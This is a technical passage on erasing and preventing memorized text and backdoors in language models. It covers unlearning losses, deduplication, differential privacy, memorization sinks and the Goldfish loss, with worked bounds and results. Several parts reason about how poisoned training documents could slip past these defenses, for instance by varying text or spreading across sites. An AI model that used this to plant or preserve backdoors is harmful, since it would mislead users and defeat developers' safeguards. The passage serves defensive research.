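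The same calculation applies to the digits of a memorized phone number, but a shift there is mostly harmless because a model that never saw the number would also give wrong digits. Erasing the number only requires the model to stop giving it, whereas removing a backdoor requires the model to label the article correctly again, as it would if it had never seen the trigger.

Chapagain and colleagues therefore train the classifier to treat an input in the same way with and without the trigger. Their loss is

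L(clean) + D(p, q) + 0.1 × (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L(clean) is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions without the trigger (p) and with it (q), summed in both directions. The third term compares the internal values h and h′ for the same two inputs, and the last term penalizes moving the weights θ far from their starting values θ₀.

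They compared the method with the strongest alternative in 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In 30 of these, accuracy on inputs with the trigger came closer to that of a model retrained without poisoned data. For film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, the results for Llama-2 7B were:

| | Reviews changed to the attacker's label | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 20% | 79% |
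| Strongest alternative | 6% | 67% |
| Retrained model | Not reported | 79% |

The alternative looks better if you measure only the attacker's label, but it leaves the trigger with more influence. Its accuracy varied widely between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Neither approach worked on Mistral 7B for the same kind of trigger in news articles. Accuracy there was about 46 per cent, compared with 79 per cent after retraining.

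The method needs an estimate of the trigger, which the researchers obtained by searching the training data for clusters of suspicious examples. It also has no obvious equivalent for memorized records, because it relies on a question still having a correct answer for the model to learn once the planted word is removed. A request for Ilse Quarnby's phone number has no correct answer without her name.

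### Hidden or erased text

Gated Subspace Steering hides content rather than erasing it. It leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who turns off the correction gets the original model back. It can also reduce exact copying while leaving the output similar to the original text. In Pythia 2.8B, at a low strength, exact reproduction fell from 54 to 25 per cent, while the share of outputs that were very similar in meaning but not identical rose from 31 to 36 per cent.

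Changing the weights doesn't guarantee erasure either. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained models to prefer paraphrases over text they had memorized. For a memorized passage x and its paraphrase y, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β ln [π(x) / π₀(x)])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more likely relative to the passage.

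The researchers collected 16,000 passages from the web that Llama-3.1-8B reproduced almost exactly. After training on these passages and their paraphrases, the model also reproduced far less text from books, with the share of excerpts it largely reproduced falling from 15.6 to 1.6 per cent. Standard unlearning aimed at the book excerpts removed nearly all of them but hardly reduced copying in creative writing.

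The training passages came from general web text, so they are very unlikely to have covered all the book excerpts. The model more likely learned to copy less in general. This would fit Lasy and colleagues' proposal that a compact circuit controls recall while the memorized content is spread through the model. It also resembles the transfer between backdoors, where training on a few examples suppressed others that the researchers had not targeted.

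Another version of the training provides more direct evidence that the text remains. Chen and colleagues put "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" in the system prompt and rewarded the memorized passage in the first case and the paraphrase in the second. They applied this to Tulu3-8B, a chat model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and mixed in general chat training:

| | Famous books and poems largely recited | Web passages largely reproduced |
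|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| After training, "Copying: Yes" | 27.5% | 16.1% |
| After training, "Copying: No" | 10.5% | 7.6% |

The same weights produced both lower rows, so much of the text missing under "Copying: No" must still be stored. The simpler version of the training may leave less of it stored, because the "Copying: Yes" examples may have helped to preserve it. After the simpler training, Llama-3.1-8B recited only 1.5 per cent of the famous texts, down from 26.5 per cent.

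A text can also stop appearing while its probability remains very high. Suppose training lowers the probability of every token in a memorized 32-token passage to just under 0.5. Another token could then be more likely at each step, so the passage might never appear under greedy decoding. But it would still be about 10³² times as likely as a passage whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20. Cooper and colleagues' comparison with text from outside the training data would reveal this remaining high probability.

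The system prompt works much like a backdoor trigger, since a short string switches recitation on or off. It isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, because its wording gives a reason for the change. But it shows that a model can learn to switch recitation on or off while retaining the memorized text, much as the secret instruction in Zhang, Sun and colleagues' attack gave access to stored queries.

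Hidden content can return after further training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues recovered long passages from books by fine-tuning chat models that normally withheld them, and some backdoors in Llama models came back after fine-tuning had apparently removed them. Huang and colleagues found that new prompts alone can recover memorized text that had apparently been erased. Sakarvadia and colleagues scored their edited models on the standard prompts, so BalancedSubnet may have hidden the noise and backdoors rather than erased them, even though it scored zero on both.

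## Prevention: deduplication, private training and changes to the training loss

If a model never stored a text, no prompt or further training can recover it. Developers can keep a model from storing text by cleaning the training data, limiting how much any one example changes the weights, or changing which tokens and neurons take part in learning. Most of the evidence for these methods concerns memorization. For some of them, the effect on backdoors is only inferred from how the method works.

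### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data. Xiong and colleagues describe two studies from 2022 that showed its value. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on data without near-copies and exact repeats. Kandpal and colleagues found that models seldom memorize text with few copies, and that memorization rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. If it rose with the square of that number, for example, cutting ten copies to one would reduce memorization a hundredfold.

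Later experiments support this but also show the limits of deduplication. In *Hubble*, a single copy of a planted text had almost no effect on the model. But Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a model can learn a text from near-copies, so removing only exact copies isn't enough. Deduplication can also waste useful data. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) mixed 5,000 short children's stories into a general web corpus. Their 360-million-weight model predicted new stories better after training on the 5,000 repeatedly than after training on each one once.

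These experiments didn't involve backdoors, but deduplication probably wouldn't remove the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. Those 250 documents shared only the trigger, so a filter that looks for repeated passages of, say, 50 tokens would keep them all. The filter would stop an attacker who posted one document 250 times, but varying the text is easy.

A long fixed reply would be easier to catch. If all 250 documents ended with the same 200 tokens, the filter would leave that reply in only one of them. "Service unavailable." is far too short for the filter to detect, and a switch into German has no fixed text to match. To catch the trigger itself, a developer would have to search for repeated words or phrases, as Wang and colleagues' cleaning method does.

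### Differential privacy for one record

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one training record, whatever the record contains. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee, and δ is normally tiny. The same limit applies to anything computed from the model, including the text it generates.

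Suppose a model trained without Ilse Quarnby's directory entry would give her seven-digit number with probability one in ten million. If ε is 2, training on the entry can raise that probability to at most e² times its original value, or about 7.4 in ten million, plus δ.

Since the definition compares training with and without a record, it also limits counterfactual memorization. If the measure of how well a model predicts x runs from 0 to 1, then

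mem(x) ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (average score of models trained without x) + δ

A model that guesses 10 per cent of a phone number's digits correctly could predict at most 74 per cent of them after private training on the number with ε = 2. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for content the model has almost no chance of guessing, such as the complete number.

Developers usually train privately with a method called DP-SGD. It shortens (or "clips") each example's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the gradients, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC in every direction. Clipping limits how much one example can contribute to the sum, and the noise hides that contribution.

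### From one record to many

A backdoor usually comes from many records, as does a phone number that appears on forty websites. To extend the guarantee to k records, change them one at a time. Let p₀ be the probability of some outcome before any change and pₖ the probability after k changes. Each change multiplies the limit by e^ε and adds δ:

p₁ ≤ e^ε p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) p₀ + (e^ε + 1)δ

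pₖ ≤ e^(kε) p₀ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This property is called group privacy. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes a guarantee of kε for k records, and the allowance for δ grows too. For the phone number, with ε = 2 and δ left out, the limits are:

| Records with the number | Factor e^(2k) | Highest possible probability of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00007% |
| 4 | 2,981 | 0.03% |
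| 8 | 8.9 million | 89% |
| 9 | 66 million | No limit |
| 250 | about 10²¹⁷ | No limit |

With 250 poisoned documents, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰. No probability can exceed 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor that works every time. The limit depends only on how many records carry the content, so it doesn't rule out recall of a number repeated in 250 records either.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) calculates the minimum number of records an attacker must change to reduce a non-negative quantity, such as the model's average error on the attacker's chosen answers. If δ is zero, reducing that quantity by a factor of τ takes at least ln τ / ε records. The minimum for a hundredfold reduction is 47 records when ε is 0.1 and 3 when ε is 2, though an actual attack may need many more.

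### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight language model, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, counting repeated sequences as separate records. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times. For a document that fits in one sequence and appears seven times, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. If a document takes up 13 or more sequences, including repeats, the δ term alone exceeds 1. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so many would take up two or more sequences per copy.

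To test for memorization, the developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its next 50 with the original. They found no exact matches and no approximate ones (differing by at most 10 per cent). If the samples were random, the true rate is very probably below 3 in a million. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a rate below 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 in a million, for ordinary models in the same kind of test. Newer training methods don't explain the difference, because VaultGemma used the same data and older training recipe as Gemma 2. However, the Gemma 2 models are larger, which would raise their rate somewhat.

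VaultGemma's training settings suggest why private training can work better than its guarantee implies. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences each, so the model saw each sequence about four times. If C is the clipping limit on each sequence's gradient, one sequence could push the weights in any given direction by at most about 4C. With a noise multiplier of σ = 0.614, the noise in that direction added up to about 0.614 × √100,000 ≈ 194C, far more than the sequence's contribution. But 250 sequences pushing in the same direction could contribute about 1,000C, five times the noise.

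This calculation ignores forgetting and changes in the learning rate, and real gradients never align perfectly. It suggests that a model trained with this level of privacy could still learn a backdoor from 250 poisoned examples, or a phone number from 250 copies. VaultGemma's developers report no backdoor test, so this is an inference.

Private training also made VaultGemma less capable. It answered 11 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On questions about social situations the scores were closer, at 46 and 49 per cent, though guessing alone gives about 33. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also measured lower factual accuracy, with average scores on science topics of 39.5 per cent for VaultGemma and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. Feldman's theory would predict a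 loss on rare facts in particular, but VaultGemma is weaker in general, so these results fit the theory only loosely.

### Does private training stop poisoning in practice?

Experiments with small models suggest that private training can resist poisoning better than its guarantee implies. Ma and colleagues attacked privately trained regression models, in one case to make the model rate a poor wine highly. The attacks worked when they changed enough examples, such as 100 of 1,598 wines, but never did as much damage as the theory allows. Either private training protects better than its guarantee, or stronger attacks exist.

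Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that privacy itself is not the defense. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten threes from fives, replacing five training examples with wrongly labelled copies of one test image. They then measured vulnerability as

V = (L(private, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean)) / (L(ordinary, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean))

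where L is the loss on that image. Full protection gives 0 and no protection gives 1. The median was 9.2 at ε = 2 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so the more private models looked more vulnerable.

But V also counts errors caused by the noise. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for an ordinary model trained on clean data, 0.2 for an ordinary model trained on poisoned data, and 1.0 for a private model trained on either. V is then 9, although the poison had no effect on the private model. Oprea and Jagielski include these errors deliberately, because a wrong answer is harmful whatever caused it. But testing whether a private model learned the poison requires comparing it with a private model trained on clean data. The attack also had no trigger, so it resembles memorization of one wrong label more than a backdoor.

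Clipping without noise did better, reducing vulnerability for 45 to 60 per cent of the target images at three of the four clipping lengths tested. This could work because surprising examples have large gradients. Suppose 9,950 clean examples have gradients of length 0.01 and 50 poisoned ones have gradients of length 1. The poisoned examples then supply 33 per cent of the total length. Clipping every gradient to 0.01 cuts their share to 0.5 per cent. Clipping would also shrink the share from a surprising phone number.

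Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, tested backdoors in text classifiers. They poisoned less than 0.5 per cent of the training data, using the phrase "differential privacy" as the trigger. In six of nine combinations of model and dataset, clipping or noise cut the attack success rate to below 5 per cent and cost less than 5 per cent in accuracy. BERT was harder to protect. The table gives its attack success rates, less the share of inputs that it mislabelled even without the trigger:

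| Dataset | Clipping alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 91% | 34% |
| Wikipedia topics | 99% | 99% | 45% |
| Types of question | 95% | 80% | 31% |

For film reviews and Wikipedia topics, σ was only 0.005. A single example can then move an update by up to 200 times the noise in the same direction, so there is practically no privacy guarantee. The backdoor still lost about half of its strength or more, and accuracy barely fell. Training with a weak privacy guarantee can therefore be a useful defense, though a trigger that works a third of the time is still dangerous.

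Studies disagree on how well differential privacy prevents image backdoors. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) reports attack success rates below 0.5 per cent in every private model tested. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) describes a 2020 study by Hong and colleagues in which DP-SGD did little against backdoors. In the 2023 paper's own experiments, more noise lowered both the attack success rate and accuracy, and the balance between the two depended on the optimizer. Differences in settings may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

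Razmi and colleagues also found that PATE, a private training method, resisted backdoors. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, then trains a final model on their noisy majority vote. Razmi and colleagues credit the separation rather than the noise, since a few poisoned teachers can't outvote the rest. An attacker who poisons every part of the data might still plant a backdoor.

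Direct tests on generative language models are harder to interpret. Zhang, Sun and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B that releases private queries, then fine-tuned the model on such queries with DP-SGD. One of their leakage scores fell from 50.9 without DP-SGD to 0.9 at ε = 4 and 1.3 at ε = 100. Very little leaked even at ε = 100, where the formal privacy guarantee is too weak to protect a single record. But accuracy on mathematics problems also fell, from 14.0 to between 1.2 and 4.6 per cent, so the model may have leaked little because it learned little. The test doesn't show whether the backdoor survived.

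*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studied an attack on question-answering models in federated learning. The server that combines the participants' updates reconstructs data from them and uses it to plant a backdoor. Clipping and light noise made the reconstruction less accurate and the model less useful, but did not eliminate the backdoor. The paper doesn't present noise this light as a practical form of private training. The participants also added the noise to their own updates, not to the poison, so the result is only weak evidence about private training on poisoned data.

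Private training can also prove that an attack will fail if it changes few enough training records. Suppose a developer trains a two-label classifier many times with fresh randomness and takes a majority vote. If 99 per cent of the runs would give the right label, then, ignoring δ, changing k records can raise the share of wrong votes from 1 per cent to at most e^(kε) per cent. The right label keeps its majority if kε is less than ln 50 ≈ 3.9. At ε = 2, this guarantee covers one changed record, and covering 250 would require ε below 0.016. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter limits by using the whole trade-off between ε and δ, and also covers small changes to the test input. It demonstrates these limits on two datasets of small images, but training a large language model many times would be far more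 expensive.

### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues tried to control where a model stores repeated text instead of preventing storage. They had found that switching off selected neurons could remove memorized strings of random tokens with little other damage to the model, but that this didn't work as well for memorized stories. Memorization of ordinary text apparently relies on components that the model also needs for language in general.

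The "memorization sinks" method keeps 70 per cent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer always active and reserves the rest as a pool of sinks. Each document has an ID that activates a fixed 30 per cent of the pool, so a repeated document always uses the same sinks. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

A theorem about forgetting explains why memorized text should collect in the sinks. In a simplified model with one trained layer, let z be the score of the memorized next token just after the model has trained on the repeated text. After m training steps on other texts,

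new score ≤ z − γ × m × s × c

where γ is the learning rate, c is the lowest probability the model gives any token, and s is the smallest similarity between the neurons' activity on the memorized text and on the others. Each step on another text lowers the scores of tokens that aren't next in that text. If the neurons respond similarly to both texts, the memorized token's score falls too.

A sink forgets less because fewer other texts activate it. Suppose a text occurs k times among N steps, and a share p of the other texts activates its sinks. If c is the same for every token, Ghosal and colleagues' bounds become

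score from the always-active neurons ≤ γ × [k(1 − c) − (N − k) × s × c]

score from the sinks ≥ γ × [k(1 − c) − (N − k) × p × s × c]

With 100 copies, 100,000 other steps, s = 0.5, c = 0.001 and p = 0.3, these are about 50γ and 85γ. If s is zero, both are about 100γ. It is nearly zero for an invented trigger or an equally rare name, so switching off the sinks may leave much of the content behind in those cases.

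Switching off the sinks reduced memorization substantially but not completely. In a small model, it raised the loss on repeated stories to about 66 per cent of its level in a model that hadn't memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, it closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models trained normally on the repeated data. Ghosal and colleagues leave deliberate extraction attempts to future work, so we don't know how much of the remaining text an attacker could recover.

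They didn't test triggers either. In their larger experiments, a document's ID is computed from its tokens, so 250 different poisoned documents would have 250 IDs and activate different sinks. The always-active neurons would help learn the trigger from all 250, so a backdoor would probably still work, whether the planted reply is "Service unavailable." or an answer in German. Ghosal and colleagues' test with inconsistent IDs supports this, since the method tolerated errors in 10 per cent of the IDs but worked much less well at 50 per cent.

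Assigning IDs by topic or domain, as Ghosal and colleagues suggest, might help. If all pages from one website shared an ID, poison from that site would activate the same sinks. Switching those sinks off might break the link between the trigger and German without harming the model's ability to write German. An attacker could respond by spreading the poison over many sites.

### The Goldfish loss

The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

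loss = −Σ gₜ × ln q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where gₜ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 otherwise, and the program averages over the tokens it keeps. If it skips one token in four, the model never practises predicting a quarter of the passage, though it still reads those tokens as context for later ones. The tokens just before a position determine whether the program skips it, so repeated copies lose the same tokens. With a fresh random choice each time, the model would eventually train on all of them.

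To recite 100 tokens, the model has to guess the roughly 25 that were left out of the loss. If it guesses each correctly 80 per cent of the time, it gets all 25 right with a probability of 0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.4 per cent. The *Apertus* models were trained with this loss and did not recite the book passages planted in their data, which gives the method some empirical support. Short secrets have less protection. If a phone number has four unpredictable digits and each is a separate token, the loss includes all four about 0.75⁴ ≈ 32 per cent of the time.

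The *Apertus* result concerns book passages, so the Goldfish loss's effect on a backdoor is again an inference. The loss doesn't hide the trigger, because the tokens it skips stay in the input. A behavioural backdoor also doesn't depend on any particular token. If the planted answers are in German, three quarters of their tokens still teach the model to switch languages. Even if the attacker had to make up for every lost token, they would need 333 examples instead of 250.

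How much of a fixed reply the model learns depends on the reply's length. Suppose the program uses the previous 13 tokens to decide whether to skip a token. In a short reply such as "Service unavailable.", those 13 tokens always include part of the question, which varies, so the program skips different tokens in different examples and the model learns the whole reply. In a 200-token reply, every token after the first 13 has the same context each time, so the program always skips the same 47 or so tokens and the model never trains on them. The model would probably get some of these wrong but still produce most of the reply, so a test for the exact text would miss the backdoor.

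A model can learn a private number in the same way as a short planted reply. If forty websites introduce Quarnby's number in different words, the program skips different digits on different sites, and the model can learn every digit.
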